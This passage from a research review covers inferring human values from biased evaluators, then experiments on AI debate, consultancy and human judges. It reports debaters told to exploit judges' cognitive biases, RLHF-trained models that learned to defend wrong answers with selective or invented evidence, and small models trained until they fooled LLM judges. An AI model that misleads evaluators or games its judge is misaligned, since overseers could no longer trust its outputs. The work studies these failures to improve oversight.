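They also argue, but don't prove, that the true explanation is much more complex than the useless ones, because it would have to specify the size of every bias. For example, people will pay more or less for goods after seeing an irrelevant number, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational. Even if this conjecture is false, simplicity gives no reliable way to tell the true pair from its reverse.

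Explanations that are "about as simple" as each other can still differ enough in length for Occam's razor to favour one strongly. In the usual mathematical version of the razor, each extra bit of program length halves an explanation's probability, so a difference of 10 bits would favour the shorter one by about 1,000 to 1. The theorem limits the size of the difference but doesn't establish that the true pair is the shorter one.

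It may still be possible to infer people's values. People infer each other's values all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this that people must share assumptions that don't come from observation alone, which they call normative assumptions. Hosseini and colleagues rely on one when they assume that reliable experts outnumber adversarial ones.

Information about how someone reaches a decision could also help. In another of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls a bet from Bob, who is playing very confidently. She may want his money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and think, based on his confidence, that she will. Anyone who could observe her decision process could tell whether she was relying on the cards or on Bob's manner. A developer can ask evaluators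 for their reasons, but their answers are also behaviour, and treating those answers as honest and accurate is another assumption.

### Learning biases from known goals

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested two assumptions that could get around the impossibility result. One is that the developer knows what people want in some tasks, and the other is that people are close to rational. In both cases, the researchers also assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks.

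The demonstrators were simulated people moving through small mazes with rewards in some squares. Some planned perfectly. Others looked only a few steps ahead, gave in to nearby temptations, took detours to avoid temptation, or misjudged the risk of slipping. Each type also had a version that chose partly at random.

With known goals, the method has two steps:

1. The researchers show a neural network 7,000 examples with the rewards included, and train it to predict the demonstrator's moves. The network learns how that demonstrator plans.
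2. They keep the network fixed and look for the rewards that best explain the demonstrator's moves in 1,000 other mazes.

When the demonstrator's goals are unknown, they first train the network to imitate a simulated perfect planner, then adjust the network and the rewards together to fit the demonstrator's moves. They score each method by how much true reward an agent would earn if it planned perfectly for the inferred rewards.

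| Method | Average share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Assume that the demonstrator plans perfectly | 67.0% |
| Assume that the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational | 79.7% |
| Learn the biases, with known goals in some tasks | 89.5% |
| Learn the biases, starting from a perfect planner | 86.4% |
| Learn the biases, with neither assumption | 2.6% |

Learning the biases did better on average than assuming the wrong ones. We would expect the last row from the impossibility result, since nothing in that version of the method favours the true rewards over their reverse.

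However, the neural network was not very good at planning. When the demonstrator planned perfectly, an exact planning algorithm recovered rewards worth 98.1% of the maximum, compared with 86.9% for the network that had learned from known goals. The exact algorithm, which assumed perfect planning, also beat both learning methods on every biased demonstrator that didn't choose at random. In these mazes, then, ignoring a bias often lost less reward than using an inaccurate planner. Ignoring randomness could do much more harm, and the exact algorithm scored as low as 8.7% on the demonstrators that did choose at random.

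Shah and colleagues, who used no human data, concluded that developers would need to combine learning from data with what psychologists already know about biases. Better neural networks might reduce the planning errors, but they wouldn't remove the need for one of the assumptions.

### Calibrating on known answers

A question with a known answer is the equivalent, for evaluators, of a known goal. The developer mixes such questions into the evaluator's work, measures the errors and uses the results to correct other judgements. This assumes that the evaluator is trying to answer correctly, which is usually reasonable for questions of fact.

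Suppose evaluators compare 200 pairs of answers that the developer knows to be equally good, with one answer in each pair longer than the other. If they choose the longer one 73% of the time, the length term in the evaluator model is about 1.0, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.7 to 1.3. In the earlier example, 55% of evaluators preferred a longer answer, but the length effect was unknown, and any effect above 0.20 would mean that the shorter answer was better. With this estimate, the developer can conclude that the shorter answer was better, provided that length sways evaluators equally in both cases.

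The errors evaluators make on easy tasks may not predict their errors on hard ones. Evaluators might check school algebra line by line, so that length has no effect on their verdict, but take length as a sign of thoroughness in a research proof they can't follow. Calibrating on algebra would then give a length effect of zero, and the corrected scores would still favour longer proofs. More algebra questions would make the developer more confident in the wrong correction. Shah and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with their own method, because people probably have different biases in different tasks.

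This is a serious limitation for scalable oversight because many of the questions that matter have no known answers, an objection Wei Dai raised to Irving's proposal.

A partial solution is to test evaluators on questions that are hard for them but not for everyone. Non-specialists could judge work that specialists have already checked, or the developer could hide known errors in difficult material. These tests are more informative than easy questions, but the results carry over only if specialists at the limit of their knowledge make the same kinds of mistakes as non-specialists do at theirs, and if the hidden errors resemble those that an AI system would make.

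The developer can also check whether a bias changes with difficulty. If the length effect is 0.1 on easy questions, 0.4 on moderately hard ones and 0.9 on the hardest ones with known answers, a single average correction would be wrong. The trend suggests a larger effect on even harder questions, though it doesn't show how much larger.

Calibration can also go out of date. In the experiments by Jain and colleagues, people became more accurate with practice, so error rates measured in the first round would have overstated their errors in the later one.

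### What a slightly wrong model costs

Even good calibration leaves some error in the evaluator model. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied how this error affects the inferred reward. They measured the model's error by its KL divergence from the person's real behaviour, which is zero if the model gives every action the right probability. They measured the error in the inferred reward by the squared distance between the true reward parameters, θ*, and the inferred ones, θ̃.

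In the worst case, a tiny error in the model of a person can cause a huge error in the inferred reward. Suppose a dial can take any setting from 0 to 1, and the developer wants to know which end a person prefers. The person prefers the low end but greatly overvalues a very narrow range of settings near the top. The developer's model leaves out this quirk but is still almost perfectly accurate, because the range is so narrow. If the only recorded choice falls within that range, though, the developer will infer that the person prefers the high end.

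Hong and colleagues prove that if the possible actions are continuous, a case like this exists for any dataset and any assumed model, however small the model error has to be. In such a case, the squared reward error is more than half its largest possible value. They consider such cases unlikely in practice, since the person's quirks have to exactly match the actions the developer happened to record.

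An evaluator who chooses between two answers doesn't have a continuous range of actions, so the theorem doesn't apply directly. But there are an enormous number of possible answers, and a model of the evaluator can be accurate on average while missing a quirk in how they judge a rare kind of answer. That quirk would seldom matter in ordinary data, but it matters much more if training steers the AI system towards such answers, as the selection argument implies.

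The more hopeful result by Hong and colleagues is an upper limit on the reward error:

E‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × (average KL divergence)

The average is over the situations the person actually encounters. The limit holds if both the real behaviour and the model are strongly log-concave in the reward parameters, where c measures how strongly. Roughly, this means that if raising a reward parameter makes an action less attractive, raising it further can't make the action attractive again. For example, if chocolate gets better, someone who already prefers it to vanilla shouldn't switch to vanilla. Hong and colleagues found that many natural biases satisfy the condition, but they give a simple navigation task that violates it.

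Suppose c is 0.5 and the average KL divergence is 0.01, which is about the error of predicting 57% for a choice that a person makes half the time. The expected squared error is then at most 0.04, which corresponds to a distance of 0.2. Because the limit on the squared error is proportional to the KL divergence, halving that distance requires cutting the divergence to a quarter.

The guarantee can also be too weak to use for particular biases. Hong and colleagues derive an upper limit on the KL divergence when the model's discount factor, which represents how much a person cares about the future, is wrong. If there are five actions, rewards are at most 1, the model's discount factor is 0.99 and the person's is 0.9, the limit is 900.

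Their experimental results were more encouraging than these limits. In three small grid worlds, they simulated people who underestimated the risk of slipping or cared too little about the future. Small errors in the model of the person led to small errors in the inferred reward. The same was true in a version of the game Lunar Lander where the unknown parameter was the position of the landing pad and the simulated players misjudged the controls or were still learning.

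They also collected Lunar Lander games from ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to imitate these players and treated it as the true human behaviour. They then gradually mixed this imitation into a model of a near-optimal player. The closer the model came to the imitation, the more accurately it located the landing pad.

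This shows that a model can improve steadily when it moves straight towards the right answer. A developer who doesn't know the right answer might add a plausible bias that real people don't have. The experiments also involved only one unknown number at a time, whereas a reward model has to capture everything evaluators care about.

### Which errors are harmless

Some modelling errors are harmless. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) identifies which ones, assuming unlimited data and a developer's model that would recover the right ranking of policies from correctly modelled behaviour. Under these assumptions, an error is harmless exactly when the person behaves as the model would for a different reward function that ranks all policies in the same order as the person's true one. The developer infers the wrong rewards, but an AI system trained on them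 would still prefer the right policies.

Skalse and Abate prove that two reward functions rank all policies identically only if they differ by some combination of these changes:

- multiplying every reward by the same positive number;
- adding bonuses and penalties that depend on where the agent is, and that cancel out in any comparison of policies;
- moving reward between the possible results of an action without changing the average.

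Suppose the developer assumes a β of 1, but the person's β is 0.5 for everything. The developer will infer rewards half as large as the true ones, which is harmless because the ranking stays the same. But the inferred ranking can be wrong if the person's β differs between features, as in the earlier example of tone and factual correctness.

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) extend the analysis to errors that change the ranking only slightly. They conclude that a very mild modelling error can cause a very large error in the reward inferred from behaviour.

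Skalse and Abate also criticise how Hong and colleagues measure reward error. Suppose one reward function gives 0.01 to option A and zero to option B, and another does the reverse. The squared distance between them is only 0.0002, yet maximising them leads to opposite choices. Skalse and Abate instead use a distance that is zero only when two reward functions rank all policies identically. They also object that Hong and colleagues assume a single reward function fits the data best, which is false in most real cases.

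The criticism weakens the theorem more than the experiments. When the unknown is the position of a landing pad, a small numerical error means aiming close to the right place. The two groups' conclusions are compatible: Skalse and Abate show that mild errors can do great damage, and Hong and colleagues show that several natural errors did not do so in simple tasks.

### When a bias reveals more than rationality

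A developer who knows an evaluator's bias can sometimes learn more from that person than from a perfectly rational one. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) show this in *Human irrationality* by comparing how much different kinds of behaviour reveal about the underlying rewards.

In the standard evaluator model, a perfect evaluator always picks the better answer, whether it is better by 1 point or by 3. A noisy evaluator, with a moderate β, picks it more often when the gap is 3 points, so enough repeated judgements reveal how much better the answer is. A perfect evaluator's judgements reveal only which answer is better. Chan and colleagues prove that in some cases a rational person's behaviour reveals nothing about which of many possible reward functions is true, while a Boltzmann-rational person's behaviour identifies it completely.

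Systematic biases can also help reveal what a person values. In one simulation, a developer tries to infer how much a driver cares about speed by watching the driver merge into another lane. A driver who plans far enough ahead merges in much the same way under all four reward functions tested, so the developer learns almost nothing. A short-sighted driver who cares a lot about speed tries to overtake by going off the road, while one who cares less merges normally. Watching the most short-sighted driver provided about half of the information needed to identify the reward function.

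Chan and colleagues tested eight kinds of irrationality in small random environments. For seven of them, at least one strength of the bias made behaviour more informative than perfectly rational behaviour. The exception was a model of how people perceive gains and losses.

These benefits depend on having the right model. When Chan and colleagues modelled biased people as Boltzmann-rational, the inferred rewards could be worse than if they had ignored the behaviour and kept their initial guess. For example, a short-sighted person may walk to a small reward because they haven't noticed a larger one further away. Under the Boltzmann-rational model, this is evidence that the distant reward isn't much better.

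In many cases, though, the model only needed the right type of bias, even if it got the strength wrong. A model that assumed one form of short-sightedness still did much better than the standard model when the simulated people had another. If this also holds for real evaluators, psychologists' knowledge of common biases could be useful before anyone has measured them precisely.

All of these results come from simulations in which the researchers chose the bias. Biased judgements reveal what a person values only if they depend on those values. An evaluator who always picks the longer answer, whatever she wants, reveals nothing about her values, even to a developer who understands her bias perfectly.

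## How human judges perform when arguments exploit their biases

Most of the evidence on learning people's biases comes from simulated people. Researchers who study debate and similar methods have also tested real people, usually by paying non-experts to decide questions with known answers. Some of these experiments measure whether AI help makes their verdicts more accurate, and others whether an AI system can change a verdict by exploiting a bias.

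### Knowing when to defer

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022) reported an influential early test. People could talk to an unreliable language model before answering difficult questions. Some questions tested factual knowledge, and others were about stories too long to finish in the five minutes allowed. People with the model did better than either people or the model alone. Bowman and colleagues suggested that strategies such as cross-examining the model contributed to this.

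*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the transcripts and offered a less encouraging explanation. On the factual questions, people sent the model an average of 4.5 messages when they answered correctly and 5.6 when they answered incorrectly. They did best when they sent none. The same pattern appeared in a replication with a stronger model, though not on the story questions. Recchia and colleagues suspect that many people answered the factual questions themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the model's.

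This strategy can be more accurate than either the person or the model alone. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40% of the questions, and the model is right 70% of the time whether or not she knows the answer. If she defers to the model on everything she doesn't know, she will be right 82% of the time (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.7) without ever judging whether the model's reasoning is sound. Her advantage over the model comes entirely from questions that she can answer and the model gets wrong, so it shrinks as models improve, and her approval adds nothing once the model gets all of those questions right.

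The reanalysis doesn't prove that people used this strategy, because they probably talked for longer about harder questions, which they were more likely to get wrong anyway. But it still makes the original result weak evidence that people can catch the mistakes of a model more capable than themselves.

### Checking a model that is usually right

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments in which participants were unlikely to know the answers. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. Each had two possible answers, and a model from OpenAI answered about 75% of the questions correctly.

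In the first experiment, 192 people recruited online answered four questions each after chatting with the model. Half first read arguments the model had written for both answers. Those who only chatted were right 69% of the time, significantly less often than the model alone, which was right 75% of the time. Those who also read both sides were right 73% of the time, not significantly different from the model. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat et al., 2025), a longer version of the paper, reports that reading both sides made people more accurate on the questions the model got wrong but gave no overall advantage.

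It is hard to be more accurate than a model that is usually right, because there are so many correct answers to reject by mistake. If the model is right 75% of the time, overruling it improves accuracy only when people reject its wrong answers at more than three times the rate they reject its right ones. Someone who rejects 30% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones will be 75% accurate, the same as someone who accepts everything. If the model were right 95% of the time, people would have to reject its wrong answers at more than 19 times the rate of its right ones.

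The second experiment gave people much more time. The researchers hired 106 freelancers in the UK to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, participants estimated how likely each answer was to be correct, then read the model's answer and its reasons. The researchers had told them that the model was right most of the time but not always. Participants then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without AI tools, and gave a final probability. Half also received research guidelines from the model, a list of six questions to look into.

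The guidelines didn't help. People who received them were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for the others, about what each group would have scored by accepting every answer. Among the first 67 participants, those with guidelines did slightly but significantly worse. The remaining 39 showed no such difference.

More worryingly, when the model was wrong, people's confidence shifted towards its answer after they read it, and shifted further after they did their own research. The shift was smaller than when the model was right, so the research was of some use. But many treated the absence of contrary evidence as confirmation. One participant found nothing that specifically disputed the AI's answer and concluded that it must be correct.

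Finding no contradiction is good evidence for an answer only if the search would probably have found one had the answer been wrong. Experts in law, surgery and other fields reviewed the guidelines for the 12 questions that the model got wrong. They thought that only 39% of the questions suggested in the guidelines were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. A participant could diligently work through the rest and learn nothing about the model's mistake.

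Recchia and colleagues tested simple forms of assistance, and they say their results provide little evidence about full debates with several rounds. They recommend that future experiments use a harder comparison called open consultancy, in which the AI system argues for the answer it would normally give. In ordinary consultancy, researchers assign the system the wrong answer half of the time, so always trusting it gives 50% accuracy. They knew of no published experiment in which people using an oversight method had beaten open consultancy with a leading model.

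### Debate against a mistaken belief

Carro and colleagues tested debate on people who often started with the wrong belief. They wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten scientific and technological developments. In one pair, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The false one was that the government had funded research into such flights and then decided they weren't viable. Someone who thinks nobody has ever built a supersonic aircraft will probably choose the false one.

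Participants first gave their belief about the general topic, then chose one of the two specific statements and said how confident they were. Next they read a debate between two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, each making three speeches of up to 100 words. In the consultancy condition, participants instead questioned a single copy that argued for one statement. Finally, all participants chose between the two statements again.

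The study included 507 people, but they were spread over five experiments, and the main result rests on 92 of them.

| Condition | Sample | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 people | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 92 people | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a related question | 89 people | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Debate, then a majority vote | 72 groups of three | 43.1% | 62.5% |
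| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 72 groups of three | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The gains from debate on the same question and from both kinds of voting were statistically significant.

In the main debate condition, 19 people switched from the wrong statement to the right one and only four switched the other way. The group began below 50% accuracy, so guessing again could also have raised its score, but it would have replaced many right answers with wrong ones. In consultancy, 16 people switched to the right answer and 18 switched away from it, yet average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, compared with a rise from 58 to 68 after debate.

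The comparison between debate and consultancy is less reliable than the before-and-after comparison. The final accuracies differ by about 9 percentage points, which could easily happen by chance with groups of 92 and 80. Consultancy was also unlikely to help, since the consultant defended the false statement half of the time.

Debate weakened people's mistaken beliefs but did not fully overcome them. Accuracy rose from 20% to 44% among people who started with the wrong general belief, so most of them still chose the false statement. It rose from 62% to 70% among those who started with the right one. Neither change was statistically significant on its own.

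To study voting, Carro and colleagues combined 216 people from the main debate condition and two others, in which people went on to discuss the debate with each other or with language models. After the experiments, they sorted these people into groups of three who had read the same debate but had not voted together, and counted the verdicts each person had given before any discussion. When most members of a group had started with the wrong general belief, the weighted vote was right only 44% of the time after debate. Jury theory predicts this problem when jurors share a misconception. When people actually discussed a debate with each other, for up to ten minutes after reading it, their accuracy stayed at about 62% while their confidence rose.

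Carro and colleagues used unfamiliar topics on which people's beliefs are probably weak. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) had studied stronger beliefs, about COVID-19 and climate change, and divided judges into those with mainstream views and those with sceptical ones. According to Carro and colleagues, debate improved accuracy less in that study than in theirs, but their judges started from a lower level and so had more room to improve.

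Language models gave mixed results as judges in the experiments by Carro and colleagues. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% after debate, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small model from Google, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The larger models had probably already learned many of the facts in training, so debate gave them less new information.

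By those figures, a person who simply asked GPT-5.2 would have been right far more often than the people who read the debates. Asking the model directly is essentially open consultancy, but it depends on trusting GPT-5.2, and developers need oversight for cases in which they don't know whether they can trust the model.

### Arguments written to exploit a bias

The debaters in those experiments tried to persuade, but nobody had told them to exploit the judges' biases. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) told debaters to do so.

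The debates used four short detective stories, about a missing quarterback, a diamond necklace, a briefcase and a school trophy. One AI debater accused the real culprit, and the other accused an innocent suspect whom many readers of the original story had also found suspicious. Each side described the scene, argued its case and gave a rebuttal. The judges read only the debate, so they knew only what the debaters chose to mention about the crime.

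Liu and colleagues then rewrote one side's argument and rebuttal in one of four ways:

- **Anchoring:** the debater keeps returning to the facts in its opening speech, so that they frame everything afterwards.
- **Verbosity:** the debater uses more words and adds a supporting reason.
- **Fallacies:** the debater relies on a faulty form of reasoning, such as a false choice between two options.
- **Jargon:** the debater uses legal, forensic or technical language that adds no substance.

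Each manipulation appeared on the culprit's side in some versions and on the innocent suspect's side in others. With two variants of each and one unaltered debate per story, there were 68 debates in total. The final sample was 369 people recruited online. Each person judged one debate and earned a small bonus for a correct verdict. A manipulated debate was read by 297 people and an unaltered one by 72.

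The manipulations shifted verdicts towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval: 2.9 to 14.2). When the first speaker used a manipulation, 67% of judges chose that speaker, compared with 50% when the opponent used one. The shift is half of this 17-point difference.

| Manipulation | Shift in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
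| Fallacies | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Jargon | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Verbosity | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |

None of the four manipulations had a significant effect on its own, and there was no evidence that one worked better than another. Only about 75 people judged debates with each manipulation.

In the unaltered debates, 71% of judges chose the first speaker, slightly more than when the first speaker used a manipulation. Almost all of the observed shift in judges' choices therefore came from debates in which the second speaker used one. With only 72 judges, the 71% figure could be off by about 10 points either way, so it is unclear whether manipulation helps both speakers equally.

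### What the 8.6 points measure

Before using a manipulated debate, Liu and colleagues showed it to six language models. They kept it only if at least one model moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away, and otherwise generated a new version. The result therefore applies to manipulations that had already worked on some judge, and ordinary clumsy rhetoric would probably have less effect. But training a debater against a judge also selects for whatever works, so an experiment without selection would be less relevant to safety.

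The opponent was also at a disadvantage, because Liu and colleagues rewrote one side's speeches and left the other side's unchanged. The opponent's rebuttal therefore answered the original argument and could not point out fallacies or translate jargon that the rewriting had added. Debate is supposed to work because an opponent exposes such tricks, so a version in which the opponent could respond would be a fairer test and might produce a smaller shift.

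The experiment also doesn't show whether debate helped or harmed, because nobody judged the cases from the stories alone or after hearing a single advocate. Overall accuracy was between 51% and 52% in both the manipulated and the unaltered debates, barely better than guessing. Manipulation didn't lower it because the culprit's side used the tricks as often as the other side did.

Liu and colleagues also report that judges were right 63% of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41% when the accuser spoke second. They interpret this as a bias towards the first speaker, but each story had only one speaking order, so the two stories in which the accuser spoke first may have been easier. Varying the order within each story would help distinguish the two explanations.

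The judges were poor at noticing manipulation. When asked afterwards, 55% of those who had read a manipulated debate reported biased arguing, compared with 49% of those who had read an unaltered one. Their sensitivity in signal detection terms (d′) was about 0.17, close to zero. People who were familiar with a particular bias followed it as often as those who weren't.

The 88 people who correctly identified the manipulated side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the rest. Recognising the trick may have helped them resist it. However, they named the manipulated side after giving their verdict, and people who have just rejected a side may be more likely to call it biased. They were also no more accurate than the others, because the manipulated side was often right, and a judge who discounts every slick argument will reject some correct ones.

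Liu and colleagues suggest giving judges checklists or asking them to assess the evidence separately from the reasoning, as some courts and debating competitions do. The checklists remain untested in this setting. Judges who cited physical evidence for their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who gave other reasons. But much of that difference comes from which story the judges read, and those who cited physical evidence sided with the manipulated debater as often as the others did.

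Future debaters could be far more persuasive than this experiment's debaters, which followed written instructions and used the same tricks on everyone. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Greater persuasive skill doesn't automatically favour falsehood in a debate, because both debaters have it. But it does make a single unopposed adviser more dangerous, and it makes any bias that helps one side more than the other more harmful.

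### How both results can be true

Debate improved people's accuracy in the experiment by Carro and colleagues, and manipulation moved their verdicts in the one by Liu and colleagues. These results are compatible because the first concerns an average over debates and the second concerns a change within a debate. A simple model contains both effects:

P(judge picks the right side) = σ(t + bm)

Here t is the advantage debate gives to the truth, and b is the strength of a manipulation. m is 1 if only the correct side uses the manipulation, −1 if only the incorrect side does, and 0 if both or neither do.

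Suppose judges would be right half the time without a debate and 58% of the time after an unmanipulated debate, so t is 0.32. Liu and colleagues estimate b at about 0.37 in their regression.

| Who uses the manipulation | Chance of the right verdict |
|---|---|
| Both sides or neither | 58% |
| Only the right side | 67% |
| Only the wrong side | 49% |

Judges are still right about 58% of the time on average if each side is equally likely to manipulate them. But a debater that manipulates only when it is wrong would eliminate the benefit of debate, so the average alone doesn't show that debate works.

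The two numbers come from different tasks and different debaters, so this is an illustration, not a forecast. Even within the detective debates, the interval for b runs from about 0.13 to 0.60. Judges facing a manipulative dishonest debater would be right 55% of the time at the low end, where debate would still help, and 43% of the time at the high end, which is worse than chance. The formula also assumes that a trick works equally well for true and false claims, which nobody has tested with enough people to know.

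Whether debaters would learn to use such tricks mainly when they are wrong depends on how developers train them.

### What an evaluator model would need

The regression that Liu and colleagues fitted is already a small evaluator model. It has the same form as the standard formula with a bias term, and because the culprits are known, researchers can tell bias from good judgement. A developer would need much more data, of several kinds, to correct verdicts with it.

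One need is more precise estimates of the effects, which have margins of error of around 11 points with about 75 judges per manipulation. Precision grows with the square root of the sample size, so narrowing the margin to 3 points would take roughly 1,000 judges per manipulation. Real debaters can also be wordy and technical at the same time, and testing such combinations would take more judges still.

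The developer would also need more questions. The interval of 2.9 to 14.2 accounts for variation among judges of the same debates, but not among stories. Among judges who explained their verdicts, accuracy ranged from 72% on the quarterback story to 29% on the briefcase story. A bias might matter much more where the evidence is thin than where it is clear, but four stories are too few to show whether it does.

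Modeling individual judges requires many verdicts from each person. Participants in the studies by Liu and Carro judged one debate each, which avoids practice effects but reveals almost nothing about how judges differ. The second experiment by Recchia and colleagues gave each person 48 questions, which is closer to what a developer would need, but it didn't vary the style of the arguments.

The model must also represent what judges already believed. After the same debate, judges' error rates differed greatly depending on their starting beliefs, so a single correction would be too strong for some judges and too weak for others. Carro and colleagues could measure those beliefs by asking judges beforehand, but the question may prompt them to think harder or defend their first answer.

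Judges can easily report their confidence, but it may be a poor guide to which verdicts deserve more weight when a debater is manipulative. In the pooled debate data from Carro and colleagues, judges were right 61% of the time overall and 74% of the time when their confidence was at least 75 out of 100, so a developer might reasonably give confident verdicts more weight. In the detective debates, however, the most confident judges were right less than half of the time, and confident judges were slightly more likely to side with the manipulated debater. The tasks differ in other ways, so manipulation may not be the reason. But a weight learned from ordinary debates could give extra influence to the judges a manipulative debater had misled most.

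## What happens when AI systems are trained against a fallible judge

The debaters in the detective stories manipulated judges because researchers had told them to. A system in training gets no such instruction, but it may still learn to exploit its judge if that is easier than being right.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues studied this with human evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They applied RLHF to two language models, each with about 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. One model answered two-choice questions about long passages and argued for its answer, and the other wrote programs. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program. The evaluators didn't know whether an output came from before or after the training.

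| Task and training signal | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Share of wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar answers | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

The models' actual correctness barely changed. The last column compares results only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. In the first row, evaluators were wrong more than half of the time after training, which is worse than random guessing. The question-answering model had learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. The programming model made fewer of the common mistakes that people look for, and its code was harder to read.

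Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that bugs may explain much of this. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), but during training the model saw only about the first 482, and the reward model saw none of the passage. Usually neither model could tell which answer was right, so training could reward little except sounding right.

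Chandna and colleagues repeated the experiment in the second row with full passages and a newer model, which they let reason before answering. Reward and accuracy then rose together. When they cut the passages again, accuracy was much lower but still didn't fall as the reward rose, so the original result depended on more than the missing text. They didn't repeat the human evaluations or retrain the programming model, which had seen only part of about 30% of its problems.

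Wen and colleagues replied, reasonably, that real evaluators can't check a long document in a few minutes either. But such evaluators see only part of the work, and Lang and colleagues had already proved that RLHF can go wrong in that case. The experiment is fair evidence about RLHF when evaluators can't check the facts, but weak evidence about it when they can.

### Using comparisons to repair the examples

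Before RLHF, developers usually train a model on worked examples, which can also contain mistakes. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*, studied what happens when both the examples and the comparisons are unreliable. In most of their experiments, small language models with 2 or 7 billion parameters stood in for unreliable humans, supervising models with 7 or 70 billion on school mathematics, database queries and following instructions safely.

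Training on the small model's examples made the larger model more accurate than its supervisor, though less accurate than it would have been with correct examples. Direct preference optimisation then added little or nothing and sometimes made the model worse.

Ye and colleagues attribute this to the penalty for straying from the starting model. A weak penalty let the model learn to exploit the supervisor's errors, while a strong one kept it from changing enough to unlearn the mistakes it had picked up from the examples. When the comparisons were accurate, a weak penalty worked best and the problem disappeared.

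Their alternative uses the same kind of comparisons to correct the examples:

1. Split the examples into two halves and train a separate model on each.
2. Have each model write new answers to the questions in the half it hasn't seen.
3. Ask the unreliable evaluator to choose between each old answer and the new one.
4. Replace the old answer where the evaluator prefers the new one, up to 15% of the examples per round.
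5. Train a fresh model on the revised examples, and repeat.

This method beat preference optimisation in all four simulated settings. Starting afresh each time stops the model drifting further towards whatever the evaluator overrates. The selection argument is also weaker here, because the evaluator only chooses between two answers and the system never searches directly for the highest score. The evaluator's comparisons still mattered, since replacing examples without them made the model worse.

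Ye and colleagues say that the examples improve as long as the evaluator picks the better answer more than half of the time. This is true only if the new answers are at least as good as the old ones. If an evaluator judges 1,000 pairs, each with exactly one right answer, and picks the right one 60% of the time, 600 of the resulting examples are right. That is a gain if 500 were right before, but a loss if 700 were. The method tolerates a lot of random error, but systematic error can still make the examples worse. An evaluator whose misconception leads them to pick the right answer only 40% of the time would leave 400 right.

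Ye and colleagues also ran a version with people, who spent a minute or two writing each of 1,000 answers and up to a minute on each comparison. As before, refining the examples did better than preference optimisation, here for a model with 70 billion parameters. But the results looked most like the simulations with accurate comparisons, so haste had probably harmed the written answers more than the comparisons. They acknowledge that hurried people may err differently from people facing tasks beyond their ability. They also didn't test the form of RLHF that uses a separate reward model.

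### What sets the pace of judge hacking

A developer could also look for a judge that is harder to fool. How hard a judge is to fool might depend on how good it is or on how much better it is than the system being trained. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) tried to separate the two by training small models against judges of different sizes.

Wang tested 12 combinations of model and judge on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The models being trained were versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. The eight judges were language models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The judge read a problem and a solution, but not the correct answer, and its confidence that the solution was right became the reward.

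To measure hacking, Wang first set each judge's threshold so that it accepted 80% of correct solutions before training. The fooled fraction is then

h = (FPR − FPR₀) / (1 − FPR₀)

where FPR is the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepts and FPR₀ is that share at the start. For example, the Qwen judge with 3 billion parameters accepted 27% of the smallest model's wrong solutions at first and 86% later, so h reached about 0.8. Onset is the training step at which h first stays above a threshold, 0.5 in the main plan, for two short windows in a row. Depth is the average of h over steps 101 to 150.

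| Model trained | Qwen2.5 judge | Accuracy, start → step 150 | Solutions the judge accepts | Depth of hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 33% → 9% | 68% → 100% | 0.98 |
| 0.5 billion | 3 billion | 33% → 25% | 57% → 91% | 0.82 |
| 0.5 billion | 7 billion | 33% → 33% | 47% → 58% | 0.37 |
| 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 61% → 43% | 78% → 99% | 0.97 |
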